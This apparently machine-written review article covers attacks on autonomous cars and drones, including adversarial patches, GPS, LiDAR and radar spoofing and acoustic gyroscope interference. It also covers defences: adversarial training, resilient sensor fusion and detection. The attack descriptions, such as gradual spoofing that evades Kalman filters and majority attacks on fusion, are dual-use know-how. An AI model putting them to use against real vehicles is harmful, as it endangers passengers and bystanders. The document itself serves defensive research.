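# Combining detection, robust training and sensor fusion to defend self-driving cars and drones

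## Autonomous vehicles, attacks on them and the parts of a combined defence

Self-driving cars and drones use software to control their movement based on sensor readings. Anyone who can alter those readings, or the scene in front of the sensors, can change where the vehicle goes without breaking into its software. Researchers have done this with stickers on stop signs, with radio transmitters that imitate navigation satellites and with lasers aimed at a car's range sensors.

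The three common kinds of defence are training models on manipulated input so that they make fewer mistakes on it, fusing data from several sensors, and adding components that detect an attack so that the vehicle can respond. A combined defence uses two or more different protective mechanisms, or layers, in one system. Some papers call it a unified, hybrid or layered defence.

### From sensor reading to movement

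Self-driving cars and drones share a chain of software stages called the autonomy stack. Perception turns raw sensor data into a description of the surrounding objects. Localisation estimates the vehicle's own position and orientation. Planning chooses a path, and control converts the path into commands for steering, brakes or motors. In their survey of attacks on road vehicles, Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) point out that each stage relies on the previous stage's output being correct. A perception error can therefore cause a sudden stop.

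A self-driving car may use both LiDAR and a camera to detect a van parked ahead. The LiDAR emits infrared laser pulses and measures the light that comes back, recording the van as a cluster of points in three dimensions. A neural network encloses the cluster in a box and assigns it a confidence score. Another network draws a flat, labelled box around the van in the camera image. In one common design, late fusion, the software projects the LiDAR box into the image and treats the two boxes as one object if their overlap (the area they share divided by the area they cover together) exceeds a threshold. Early fusion merges the sensor data before detecting objects. After either kind of fusion, a tracker follows the van from frame to frame, a predictor estimates its future motion, and a planner computes a path around it.

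The localisation software combines satellite positions with readings from an inertial measurement unit (IMU), whose accelerometers and gyroscopes measure acceleration and rotation. It often does so with a Kalman filter, an algorithm that predicts the vehicle's next state and corrects the prediction with each new measurement, giving more weight to measurements with less expected error. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) survey sensor attacks on cars, ground robots and drones in *SoK*. They write that cars depend heavily on sensor fusion and detailed maps because they need to know which lane they are in.

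Waymo (2024) lists 13 cameras, four LiDAR units and six radars for the sixth-generation system in its driverless taxis, with overlapping views up to 500 metres away. Waymo (2026) announced the start of fully autonomous operation with this system. According to Automotive Dive, the system finds the car's position by matching custom maps with live sensor data. Tesla uses cameras instead of LiDAR and radar.

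Small drones carry much less navigation equipment than self-driving cars. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (Sharifi, Ghazanfari and colleagues, 2026) reports that most drones under 55 pounds (25 kg) rely on GPS alone to follow waypoints, stay inside permitted areas and return home. Some also use inertial navigation, which estimates position by adding up measured accelerations and rotations from a known starting point. Its error grows so fast that it can replace GPS for only seconds or minutes.

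Drones also have tighter timing requirements. *Controller Diagrams*, from the documentation of the open-source autopilot PX4, shows nested control loops, with an outer loop for position and an inner one for the rate of rotation. According to slides by two PX4 developers, Grob and Bresciani, gyroscope readings take two routes. A slower, unfiltered stream feeds the Kalman filter that estimates the drone's state, while a fast, filtered stream goes directly to the rotation controller, 800 times a second by default and up to 4,000 if the operator chooses. Zhang and colleagues give lower figures for PX4, with 400 cycles a second for low-level control and 100 to 250 for following a trajectory.

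When a drone's innermost control loop runs at 800 cycles a second, a false gyroscope reading can affect the controller's output within a millisecond or two, without passing through a perception stage. A protective computation that takes a tenth of a second might be tolerable in a car's object detector, but 80 of the drone's control cycles would pass before it finished.

### Attacks on the sensors

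An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a model give a wrong output. In the digital form, the attacker adds a perturbation δ to an image and keeps its size below a limit ε, small enough that a person would not notice. One standard method, projected gradient descent, repeatedly adjusts the pixels in the direction that increases the model's error. Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri (2025), in *Securing (vision-based) autonomous systems*, list success rates of 90 to 99% for this method when no pixel may change by more than 3% of its range.

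That kind of attack requires access to the image data. An attacker at the roadside would use an adversarial patch, a printed or displayed pattern that misleads a vision model when a camera records it. In the best-known example, from 2018, Eykholt and colleagues used a few stickers on a stop sign to make a classifier misread it. There was some dispute at the time about how much this mattered, since Lu and colleagues had found in 2017 that printed signs worked only at certain distances and angles. Later designers optimised their patches over many simulated distances, angles and lighting conditions. Zhang and colleagues still consider such attacks hard, though possible, when both the car and the target are moving, because the pattern stays fixed while the camera's view of it changes.

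Spoofing means feeding a sensor false signals that it processes as real. Harrison (2026), in *Researchers test AI to detect GPS spoofing in drones*, gives the example of a drone searching a ridge for a missing hiker. A false satellite signal shifts its computed position, the autopilot corrects for an error that does not exist, and the drone flies into the next valley. Jamming is cruder, since it drowns out the satellite signals and leaves the drone with no position.

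Spoofing is harder to notice when the spoofer is skilled. A clumsy spoofer makes the computed position jump suddenly, which simple checks catch. A careful one first transmits signals that match the genuine ones in frequency, phase and timing, gradually overpowers them, and then shifts the computed position little by little. Sharifi and colleagues cite reports from 2015 and 2016 that spoofing had interfered with US border-patrol drones. *How Russia is turning Ukraine's drones against NATO* (Livingstone, 2026), a news story tagged "spoofing", covers Lithuania's account of how Moscow steers Ukrainian drones onto allied soil.

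Attackers can fake the returns of ranging sensors too. Against LiDAR, they fire laser pulses timed to resemble reflections, so that the point cloud shows a vehicle that is not there and the car brakes for it. Other attacks overwrite genuine returns so that a real obstacle vanishes from the data. Both are harder at close range, because a nearby object produces a dense set of points that is difficult to imitate. Zhang and colleagues judge that faking objects closer than five metres remains difficult against modern sensors, some of which randomise the timing of their pulses or give them a recognisable signature. Radar spoofers similarly imitate the victim's waveform to create a false car, or transmit strongly enough to hide a real one.

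Sound can disturb inertial sensors. The gyroscopes in drones contain microscopic moving parts that resonate when a loudspeaker plays the right frequency, so the sensor registers a rotation that never happened. The flight controller then corrects for this false rotation and destabilises the drone. Electromagnetic interference can also corrupt the readings. Both attacks require the attacker to be close and well aligned, and background noise or shielding can make them fail.

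Most published experiments attack a single sensor. Of the 59 attacks on object detection or localisation in the survey by Zhang and colleagues, researchers had tested only four against sensor fusion. An object that disappears from the LiDAR data may still be in the camera image, so a high success rate against one sensor is weak evidence that an attack would fool a car with 23 sensors. But attackers can also target two kinds of sensor at once. In 2021, Cao and colleagues designed physical objects that disturb camera and LiDAR together, and Khan and colleagues simulated a joint attack in which an infrared laser and a LiDAR spoofer create the same phantom object.

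### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker knows the model's design and internal parameters, and can compute which change to the input raises the model's error most. A black-box attacker, who lacks that knowledge, can try inputs and observe the outputs, or develop the attack on a substitute model, because adversarial examples made for one network often mislead others. In attacks on radar, a white-box spoofer knows the parameters of the victim's waveform, while a black-box spoofer records several frames, estimates the period and slope of the frequency sweep, and predicts the next transmission.

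Researchers sometimes assume the attacker has capabilities that nobody at the roadside would have. For example, Zhang and colleagues criticise one attack that uses the victim's own LiDAR data to work out which false satellite positions to send.

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. White-box access to the model does not by itself make an attack adaptive, because an attacker may know every parameter of an object detector and still do nothing about a separate component that checks for sudden changes. Some adaptive attackers switch a projected pattern on and off in short bursts to get past anomaly detectors, and some GPS spoofers let the position error grow slowly enough to get past a Kalman filter. If researchers test a defence only with attacks that ignore it, their results apply only to attackers who do not know about it.

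### A threat model for a car and one for a drone

A threat model states what the attacker knows, can alter and wants to achieve. "The car withstands attacks" has no definite meaning without one.

**A driverless taxi in city traffic.** The car has cameras, LiDAR, radar and stored maps.

- *Knowledge:* The attacker knows the make of the sensors, the general design of the object detector and whatever the company has published about its defences. The trained parameters are secret.
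- *Means:* From the roadside or a nearby car, the attacker can put patches on signs and parked vehicles, leave objects on the road, project light and operate a LiDAR spoofer from a limited range of angles. Maps and onboard software are out of reach.
- *Aim:* The attacker wants a collision, a departure from the road or a needless hard stop. This generally requires an error that lasts over many consecutive frames and lies close to the car's path. A misread sign that leaves the car's movement unchanged does not count as a success.

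One example of an autonomous vehicle is a delivery drone that weighs under 55 pounds and flies beyond its operator's sight. It navigates by GPS and an IMU, with a barometer for altitude and a magnetometer for heading.

- *Knowledge:* The attacker has read the autopilot's public source code and knows how the drone responds when it loses its position.
- *Means:* From the ground near the route, the attacker can forge or drown out satellite signals with a software-defined radio, an inexpensive transmitter whose signal a computer generates. Acoustic interference is possible only at close range. The command link and the firmware are out of reach.
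- *Aim:* The attacker wants to divert the drone, capture it, push it into restricted airspace or crash it.

The drone's standard emergency responses also belong in its threat model. Sharifi and colleagues describe commercial drones that hover, return home or land when they lose GPS. Returning home depends on a correct position, so a spoofer can exploit that response. The same survey notes that authenticated satellite signals remain largely unavailable to civilian operators, and that limits on weight, power and cost rule out the best anti-jamming antennas. Much of the taxi's protection therefore doesn't work for the drone, such as checking LiDAR against cameras, which requires a LiDAR.

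### The protective mechanisms

Robust training changes the model itself. In its main form, adversarial training, developers generate manipulated inputs during training and adjust the model until it handles them correctly. The finished model runs as fast as a conventionally trained one, but training takes much more computation, and the model often remains vulnerable to kinds of attack that were absent from the training data.

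Sensor fusion combines the data or outputs of several sensors into one estimate, so an attacker who controls one sensor still has to overcome the others. However, an attacker can also target the rule that settles disagreements between sensors. Shen and colleagues showed in 2020 that a GPS spoofer could move a fused position estimate off the road by attacking when the GPS signal outweighed the other inputs.

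A detector checks whether the current input is under attack. Many detectors use a residual, the difference between a sensor's reading and the reading predicted by the vehicle's own model, and raise an alarm when it grows too large. Others look for patterns in recorded motion. An East Texas A&M University study described by Harrison used data from 96 real flights, 54 of them under controlled spoofing, and searched for inconsistencies in speed, direction and time without any GPS data. Every detector has a false alarm rate, the share of normal inputs that it flags as attacks.

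Recovery means keeping or regaining safe control after an alarm. The vehicle might ignore the suspect sensor and continue with the others, or slow down and stop. Recovery is essential for a drone, since an alarm alone does not keep it in the air.

Zhang and colleagues also list defences such as hardened sensor hardware and schemes in which several vehicles compare their data.

### What counts as a combined defence

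Lopez Pellicer and colleagues treat "unified defense frameworks" as a separate category, which they define as integrating different kinds of technique, such as detection and recovery, through shared features or modular layers. An ensemble instead pools the predictions of complete, independently trained models, as when five object detectors vote on each image. A combined defence could use one object detector, with a component in front that screens images and another that cleans the suspicious ones.

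The layers of a combined defence do different jobs, and some may need little computation, whereas the members of an ensemble all do the same job and each additional one needs roughly as much computation as a full model.

In practice the boundary is loose, even within the survey. It places UMoE, a fusion system that takes each sensor's uncertainty into account, among unified defences in one passage, under input pre-processing in another and among ensembles in its summary table. MixDefense carries the unified label although its individual description mentions only the detection of abnormal inputs. A reader who meets the word "unified" therefore still has to find out which parts a system contains. For four systems with the label, the survey describes these (a dash means that it mentions no such part):

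| System | Built for | Detection | Robust training | Sensor fusion | Other parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniCAD | Image classification | Yes | – | – | Noise removal, recognition of unfamiliar classes |
| UNMASK | Image classification | Yes | – | – | Reclassification from an object's parts |
| SpecGuard | Drones with spoofed sensors | Yes | – | – | Filtering, recovery |
| VisionGuard | Autonomous vehicles | Yes | – | Yes | Filtering, time-series prediction |

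None of the four combines detection, robust training and fusion, and systems that do are rare. The reported results are still good. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues report that UNMASK detects up to 96.75% of attacks and restores the correct label in up to 93% of cases, and that SpecGuard has a 92% recovery rate with 15% more computation. These figures are for whole systems, so they do not show how much each layer contributed or whether one layer alone would have done nearly as well. The survey's own scoring scheme, which favours unified frameworks, rates their suitability for vehicles and does not measure each layer's contribution either.

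Anyone building or evaluating a combined defence needs to know whether it protects better than its best single part against an attacker who knows about all the parts. They also need to know how much it reduces clean performance (how well the vehicle works when nobody is attacking it), how many false alarms it raises, and how much computing time and, for a drone, weight it adds.

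## Training models to withstand attacks

How well adversarial training protects a vehicle depends largely on which manipulations the developers include in it.

### The training objective

Ordinary training runs labelled examples through a model and adjusts its weights, the internal numbers that determine its output, to reduce the average error. Adversarial training first alters each example so that the error becomes as large as possible. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed the idea in 2014, and Madry and colleagues later gave it its usual form, a minimisation with a maximisation inside it:

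$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

- x is an input, such as a camera image, and y is the correct answer, such as the boxes around the pedestrians in it.
- f is the model and θ stands for its weights.
- δ is the alteration, with one number for every colour value of every pixel. The condition ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε means that none of these numbers may exceed ε in size.
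- L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's output departs from y.
- E is the average over the training examples.

The inner maximisation attacks the current model, usually by projected gradient descent. Starting from no alteration or from random noise, the software computes how changing each pixel would affect the loss, moves every pixel a small step in the direction that increases it, and trims any change that exceeds ε. It repeats this perhaps five or ten times. The result is a strong alteration, though not necessarily the worst possible.

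The outer part is an ordinary training step on the altered image. With δ held fixed, the software computes how the loss depends on the weights and adjusts them slightly to lower it. For the next batch of images, it computes a new attack against the updated model.

An inner search of ten steps requires eleven passes through the network, while ordinary training needs one. Free adversarial training, introduced in 2019, reduces this work by computing the gradients for δ and θ in the same pass. It uses each batch several times in a row so that δ keeps growing stronger between weight updates.

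The maximisation considers only alterations within the limit ε. When ε is 4/255, a common choice, each colour value can change by at most 4 on a scale of 0 to 255. A sticker on a stop sign changes a few pixels by far more than that, so the model never trains on anything like it. The model may still cope with stickers, but the training objective gives no reason to expect it.

### Training against patches and textures

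To train against patches, developers replace δ with δ ⊙ M, where M is a mask that equals 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. This confines the alteration to a small area, but the limit on each pixel's change there can be as high as the full colour range.

The developers then have to decide where to put the patch, since the model learns little from a badly placed one. Earlier methods tried several positions, which was practical for image classifiers because each image contains one main object. In a street scene with many objects, one method from 2020 would need n × k × (1 + t) passes for a single weight update, where n is the number of objects, k the number of search steps and t the number of positions tried at each step. With five objects, ten steps and four positions, this would mean 250 passes.

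Adversarial textures are even harder to defend against because they cover most of an object's surface, as when someone wears clothing printed with a pattern that hides people from object detectors. In *PBCAT*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found that enlarging the training patches weakened the defense. When they doubled the patch's side length, their detection score against one texture attack fell from 50.8 to 24.6, and the score against ordinary patches fell too. They suspect that a large unrestricted patch destroys so much of the object that the model has nothing left to learn from.

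### PBCAT

PBCAT, short for patch-based composite adversarial training, combines a strong alteration of a small area with a weak alteration of the whole image. For each training image, the software does the following:

1. It picks a random square inside an object's box, with sides about 28% as long as the box's diagonal. The position is random because a patch in a fixed place would reveal where the box lies. Each object has a 50% chance of receiving no patch.
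2. It divides the square into 64 smaller ones and keeps the 32 where the loss is most sensitive to change.
3. It alters these by up to 64 of the 255 colour levels.
4. It adds an alteration of up to 4 levels across the entire image.

Selecting the small squares by sensitivity takes one pass, however many objects the image contains.

Li and colleagues trained the object detector Faster R-CNN this way on MS-COCO, a set of 118,287 everyday photographs covering 80 object categories. They tested how well it found people under three attacks. AdvPatch puts a printed patch on a person, while AdvTexture and AdvCaT cover the clothing, and AdvCaT's pattern resembles camouflage. The attackers had full access to the model and adapted to each defence. The scores below are average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls when the detector misses people or draws false boxes. A box counts as correct if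 its overlap with the true box is at least one half.

| Defence | No attack, photographs | AdvPatch | No attack, rendered scenes | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2 | 37.3 | 86.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| SAC (removes suspected patches) | 96.2 | 57.1 | 85.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Jedi (removes suspected patches) | 92.3 | 64.4 | 88.1 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| FNC (limits abnormal internal signals) | 96.8 | 53.0 | 81.9 | 6.0 | 5.8 |
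| AdvOD (adversarial training, whole image only) | 95.9 | 56.1 | 92.5 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| PBCAT | 95.4 | 77.6 | 92.5 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

The paper's headline figure, a gain of 29.7 points over the best earlier defence against AdvTexture, agrees with this table, but two of its other claims conflict with the AdvPatch results. The paper calls SAC the best defence without adversarial training, but Jedi scores higher, which reduces PBCAT's lead over that group from 20.5 points to 13.2. It also claims that whole-image adversarial training beat every defence without adversarial training, but SAC and Jedi both did better than AdvOD against AdvPatch.

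PBCAT cost little clean performance here, 0.8 points on the photographs, and on the rendered scenes the score rose. The ablation, an experiment that removes parts of the method to measure their contribution, is more surprising:

| Training | AdvPatch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square patches only | 35.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Square patches and whole-image alteration | 72.8 | 24.9 | 19.5 |
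| Both, with half of the small squares chosen at random | 59.0 | 14.2 | 47.0 |
| Both, with the most sensitive small squares (PBCAT) | 77.6 | 63.3 | 56.4 |

Training on patches alone left the model slightly worse against AdvPatch than no defence. Adding the weak whole-image alteration provided most of the protection against patches, and choosing the sensitive squares provided most of the protection against textures. The results also depend heavily on settings. Keeping the top 70% of the squares instead of the top 50% cut the AdvTexture score to 19.0. The full method's AdvTexture score is 63.3 in this table but 60.2 in the main comparison, and the paper does not explain the difference.

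Detecting people was an easy case. Across all 80 categories, with patches covering only 1 to 5% of each object's box, PBCAT scored 37.8, compared with 18.4 for the undefended model. Most of the evidence also comes from digital attacks. The physical test used four videos of people in adversarial clothing, and the hardened model found them in most frames. Li and colleagues argue that digital attacks are the harder test because printing errors and changing light weaken a real pattern. Their argument is reasonable for these attacks, but none of the tests involved a moving car that had to brake in time.

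Training took 44 hours on eight graphics cards, compared with 34 for AdvOD. The method starts from a network that has already undergone adversarial training on the large ImageNet collection, and the 44 hours exclude that step, which takes a lot of computation. Such networks exist for common designs but not for the YOLO family of fast object detectors, so the researchers left YOLO out.

### End-to-end driving models

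An object detector is one stage of the autonomy stack. End-to-end driving models combine perception, prediction and planning in one large network, trained as a whole, that turns camera images into a planned path. UniAD, a well-known example from 2023, has five connected modules that track objects, map the road, forecast motion, predict which space will be occupied and plan the path.

Adversarial training is difficult for such a model because each module has its own loss, and the alteration that most harms the mapping module may hardly affect the path. In 2024, Zhang, Wang and colleagues introduced a method called MA2T in *Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving*. They describe it as the first adversarial training for these models. MA2T alters the input of every module, including the data that one module passes to the next, and chooses all the alterations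 to maximise the sum of the five losses. Every 100 batches, it also reweights the losses, giving more weight to modules whose losses are falling more slowly than the others.

The researchers first tested MA2T on recorded drives from the nuScenes dataset and measured how far the planned path strayed from the true one over the next three seconds. Under AutoAttack, the strongest standard attack they used, MA2T reduced UniAD's average error from 2.55 metres to 1.78. Without any attack, MA2T increased the error from 1.08 metres to 1.28, while conventional adversarial training increased it to between 1.38 and 1.46 metres.

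MA2T was a poor trade-off for VAD, a second end-to-end model. It reduced the error under AutoAttack by 0.11 metres, from 1.35 to 1.24, but raised the error on clean images by 0.35 metres, from 0.73 to 1.08. The hardened VAD also had a lower error under several attacks (0.89 metres in one case) than with no attack, so either those attacks were weak or the clean figure is wrong.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues also designed adaptive attacks that alter the data passed between modules. In the most severe attack, every alteration targeted the planned path. MA2T reduced UniAD's error under this attack by 3.49 metres, or 58%, but about 2.5 metres of error remained. An attacker at the roadside cannot alter data inside the network, so this result shows how the model behaves under extreme stress more than how it would perform in traffic.

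Recorded drives cannot show whether a bad path leads to a crash, because the recording continues unchanged. The researchers therefore ran a closed-loop test, in which the model's output moves the car and so changes what the cameras record next. They used the CARLA driving simulator and added one fixed noise pattern to all camera images, without access to the model's internals. CARLA's driving score combines the share of the route completed with penalties for collisions and traffic offences.

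| Measure | Undefended, no attack | Undefended, attacked | MA2T, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD, driving score | 39.42 | 37.91 | 38.86 |
| UniAD, successful emergency braking | 14.54% | 7.27% | 27.41% |
| VAD, driving score | 37.72 | 25.64 | 35.39 |
| VAD, successful emergency braking | 14.54% | 0% | 11.8% |

The noise barely affected UniAD's driving score, so there was little for the defence to restore. VAD is the informative case, but the paper gives two scores for the hardened version, 35.39 in its table and 26.87 in its text. MA2T recovered about 80% of the loss by the first figure and about 10% by the second. The success rates for individual manoeuvres fit the higher score better. UniAD's braking result is also doubtful, because the same percentage appears beside it for traffic signs. The paper gives no closed-loop score for the hardened models without an attack, so it is unknown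 whether hardening worsens normal driving. Both models also drove badly to begin with, failing at more than four in five emergency stops.

The computing time needed for training limits how far anyone can refine such a method. For UniAD, one epoch (a single pass through the training data) took a day on eight data-centre graphics cards. The researchers stopped after three epochs because further ones brought little improvement.

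Later studies have found further weaknesses in end-to-end models. *Driving in Corner Case* (2025) tested UniAD and VAD in more than 500 simulated scenes in which other cars cut in or braked suddenly. Their performance dropped notably even though the images were unaltered, a problem that training on image noise is not designed to address. A newer planner, DiffusionDrive, is vulnerable to physical patches. *Off the Rails* (2026) reports that a single patch design raised the share of cases with an unsafely short time to collision from 4.9% to 22.8%.

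Researchers have also developed defences for models that combine vision with language. *NutVLM* (2026) proposes one for driving. *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) defends models that turn images and instructions into a robot's movements by retraining only the part that processes images. That part learns to represent a scene in nearly the same way with or without a patch, while keeping its representation of clean scenes close to the original. Retraining only this part avoids much of the computation that limited MA2T to three epochs.

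### Drones that learn to navigate

Some researchers use reinforcement learning to train drones to navigate. The software tries actions in a simulator and gradually favours those that earn more reward. The result is a policy, a network that maps each observation to an action. A second network, the critic, estimates how much future reward an action will bring.

Two methods from Cranfield University apply adversarial training to this setting. In both, a simulated drone flies to a fixed destination past moving obstacles. It gets its own position from GPS and the positions and speeds of other aircraft from ADS-B, an unencrypted radio broadcast. Both methods build on action-robust training, in which the drone executes (1 − α) times its own chosen action plus α times an adversary's. The drone learns to maximise its reward while the adversary learns to minimise it.

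*Curriculum-Guided Antifragile Reinforcement Learning for Secure UAV Deconfliction under Observation-Space Attacks* (Panda, Perrusquía and Guo, 2025) starts with a policy trained at α = 0.1, then alters its observations in 13 stages of increasing strength. Strong attacks can make the critic's estimates drift so far that the policy loses what it had learned. To prevent this, training keeps the distribution of temporal-difference errors at each stage close to that of the stage before. The temporal-difference error is the reward just received plus the critic's estimate for the next step, minus its estimate for the current one. All stages together took 2.35 hours on one workstation graphics card.

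The tests used false GPS positions, which were not part of any training stage. When the position error was constant, the curriculum policy completed nearly every mission at all traffic densities, while three of the five alternatives failed almost completely. A second attack gradually shifted the drone's apparent position away from the nearest obstacle, so the drone seemed to have more room than it did. Most policies still got the drone to its destination, but the curriculum policy took the fewest steps and had the smallest error in estimated clearance.

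"Completed" here means arriving within 500 steps, even if the drone came too close to something on the way. Panda and colleagues had also already used the main test's type of spoofing attack, a constant position error, to choose among three versions of their policy by counting conflicts. The three versions had similar average results, so this probably helped only a little. They leave repeated training from different random starting points to future work, so some of the advantage could be luck.

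**Switching among policies.** *Robust Policy Switching for Antifragile Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction* (Panda and Guo, 2025) trains one ordinary policy and four robust ones, with α from 0.1 to 0.4. No single policy held up best at every attack strength; the one with α = 0.2 was best at one strength and the one with α = 0.3 at most others.

Their system chooses among policies using discounted Thompson sampling. It keeps a running count of each policy's successes and failures. The less the attack shifts the estimates of a policy's critic, the more likely that policy is to record a success. From the counts, the system forms a probability distribution for each policy's true success rate. At each step it draws a random number from every distribution and uses the policy with the highest draw, so it uses promising policies often but still tries uncertain ones. The old counts shrink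 by a fifth at each update, so the system can switch policies when the attack changes.

Panda and Guo trained the policies with one moving obstacle and tested them with four, over 100 flights. Under gradient-based attacks on the observations, switching raised the average reward by 50%. It increased the number of conflict-free flights by about 5% compared with adversarially trained policies and 10% compared with another robust method. The safety gain is much smaller than the reward gain, and the number of conflicts varied less with the adversarially trained policies.

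Switching also earned the highest reward under spoofing, but the false position was off by only 0.04 to 0.06 units, while the drone's protective zone had a radius of 1.5. Spoofing can cause much larger errors, enough to send a drone into the next valley. Switching is also hard to apply in flight, because measuring how far an attack has shifted the critic's estimates requires both the true observation and the altered one. A simulator provides both, but a drone in flight has only its sensor readings.

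### Transfer to unseen attacks

Defenders of adversarial training argue that exposure to varied attacks also protects against some unseen ones, in reply to the standard objection that attackers will use something the developers did not train on. PBCAT is good evidence for this, because it raised the AdvTexture score from 0.2 to 60.2 against an attacker with full access, although its training images contained no adversarial clothing. MA2T reduced planning errors by an average of 0.15 metres under natural disturbances such as snow and frost. The drone curriculum trained on computed alterations, and its protection extended to false GPS positions.

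However, how much protection carries over is hard to predict. When Li and colleagues applied PBCAT to DN-DETR, an object detector with a different design, it scored 56.8 against AdvCaT but only 16.8 against AdvTexture, although both attacks print patterns on clothing. On a third design, FCOS, the older whole-image training reduced the score against patches from 53.9 to 29.9, making the model easier to fool. In the drone experiments, the ordinary policy with no robust training also outperformed several robust ones under constant spoofing.

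These transfers also occur only within one kind of input. A camera model trained on patches gains no protection against false laser returns. Developers can also adversarially train a model that fuses several sensors, but they must then include attacks on each sensor.

Panda and colleagues explain mathematically when transfer should work. Assuming that rewards and estimates change smoothly enough, they bound the gap between a policy's measured performance and its performance under a new attack. The bound grows with the distance between the distribution of temporal-difference errors under the new attack and the distribution from the last training stage. An attack that looks different to a person may therefore be harmless if it produces similar temporal-difference errors. But computing that distance requires data from the new attack, so the bound cannot certify a drone against an untried attack.

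## Fusing sensors when some may be compromised

The main argument for sensor fusion as a defence is that when a spoofer makes the LiDAR detect a car that is not there, the camera can still show an empty road. Whether fusion works depends on the rule that combines the sensors' data, and engineers have designed most such rules for accuracy, without considering attackers.

### Early, mid-level and late fusion

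Types of fusion differ in how much processing each sensor's data undergoes before the software merges it. Early fusion merges raw measurements or simple features. Khan and colleagues write it as

$$F = \big[\phi_{\text{img}}(I);\ \phi_{\text{pc}}(T \cdot P)\big]$$

where I is the camera image, P is the LiDAR point cloud, T is a calibration matrix that converts LiDAR positions to the camera's coordinates, and each φ is a function that extracts features. The brackets place the two sets of features side by side, and a single network turns them into a list of objects. A false pixel therefore enters the same calculations as the genuine laser points almost from the start. No later stage has a separate camera result to compare with a LiDAR result.

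In mid-level fusion, each sensor has its own network, called an encoder, that turns its data into features describing what lies where. The model then merges these features, often on a grid that shows the scene from above. It may place them side by side or use attention, which calculates how much each feature should influence the others. If an attacker alters the camera image, the camera features change, and so do the fused features that every later stage uses.

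Late fusion runs a complete object detector on each sensor's data and then combines the results, as in the overlap test for the parked van. A corrupted image affects only the camera's boxes until that last step. The effect then depends on how the software treats objects that only one sensor detects. An attacker who compromises one sensor can create a phantom car if the software accepts such objects, or hide a real car if it discards them.

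*Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Tian, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes a late-fusion design in Apollo, the driving system of the Chinese company Baidu. According to *Fusion Is Not Enough* (Cheng, Choi and colleagues, 2023), most current research models that combine cameras with LiDAR merge features instead, because this gives better accuracy. Papers use different names for these designs. *Fusion Is Not Enough*, for example, counts the merging of features as early fusion, so checking what a system merges is safer than relying on the label.

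### Fusion for accuracy and fusion for false data

Suppose a van stands 41 metres ahead of a car. The camera places it between 38 and 44 metres away, the radar between 40 and 42, and the LiDAR between 40.5 and 41.5. The midpoint is 41 metres in each case.

Fusion designed for accuracy gives more weight to more precise sensors. If each sensor's weight is inversely proportional to the square of its interval's width, the camera gets 2% of the weight, the radar 20% and the LiDAR 78%. This works well when errors are random and independent, and a Kalman filter follows the same principle.

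An attacker who adds 22 metres to the camera's reading moves the weighted average by only half a metre, to 41.5 metres. Adding 22 metres to the LiDAR's reading instead moves the average to 58.2 metres. The error has no upper limit, because it doubles when the false shift doubles. Shen and colleagues' GPS spoofer exploited this weakness.

Fusion built to tolerate false data assumes that up to f of the n sensors may report anything, while the others are correct within their stated limits. The designer has to specify f but doesn't need any probabilities.

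### Interval fusion

The basic method comes from *Tolerating Failures of Continuous-Valued Sensors* (Marzullo, 1990), which is about industrial control programs whose sensors break down. Each sensor supplies an interval that contains the true value if the sensor is working correctly. The interval allows for limited precision and for the age of the reading, so it widens until the next reading arrives.

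The software finds the lowest and highest points that lie in at least n − f of the intervals and outputs everything between them. If no more than f sensors are wrong, the true value lies in at least n − f intervals, so the output contains it. Rushby (2002) confirmed this with a machine-checked proof in *Formal Verification of Marzullo's Sensor Fusion Interval*.

An output that contains the true value can still be too wide to use. Marzullo also proved how wide it can become:

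- If f is less than n/3, the output is no wider than the interval of some correct sensor.
- If f is at least n/3 but less than n/2, the output is no wider than the interval of some sensor, which may be a false one.
- If f is n/2 or more, the output can be arbitrarily wide.

If f is less than n/2, the output is no wider than the (2f + 1)th narrowest interval. With three sensors and f = 1, that is the widest interval. A false sensor that reports an enormously wide interval might then make the output useless, so Marzullo requires four sensors to tolerate one such failure. Three are enough if the software knows how wide each sensor's interval should be and rejects any other width.

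The method also identifies some faulty sensors. If a sensor's interval doesn't overlap the output, the interval cannot contain the true value, so the software can flag that sensor.

For the van, n = 3 and f = 1, so the software looks for points that at least two intervals cover:

| Case | Camera (m) | Radar (m) | LiDAR (m) | Output (m) | Flagged as faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 38–44 | 40–42 | 40.5–41.5 | 40–42 | None |
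| Camera false | 60–66 | 40–42 | 40.5–41.5 | 40.5–41.5 | Camera |
| Camera and radar false | 60–66 | 61–63 | 40.5–41.5 | 61–63 | LiDAR |

If only the camera's interval is shifted, the radar and the LiDAR still agree, and the output remains correct. The output also becomes narrower, because the camera's interval no longer covers the outer parts of the radar's interval.

When the radar reading also shifts, two sensors are wrong, but the software is designed to tolerate only one. The two false readings form a majority, so the software flags the only correct sensor. The output is still two metres wide, as it was without an attack, so its width does not reveal the attack. The car has about 20 metres less room than it has calculated.

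Setting f to 2 would produce an output of 40.5 to 66 metres, which contains the true distance. A cautious planner that brakes for the nearest point would stop in time. However, with f = 2, a single false sensor could report an obstacle five metres ahead and force a needless hard stop, which someone attacking a driverless taxi may want.

The method in *A Secure Sensor Fusion Framework for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2021) also requires a majority of correct sensors. It works with single values instead of intervals. It computes the average of every group of N − q sensors, where N is the total and q the number that may be false, and chooses the group whose members lie closest to their own average. In the last row of the table, it would choose the camera and the radar, whose midpoints are only a metre apart. In a simulation of ten sensors in *Optimal Fault-Tolerant Data Fusion in Sensor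 Networks* (2022), Marzullo's algorithm performed well while no more than a third of the sensors were faulty.

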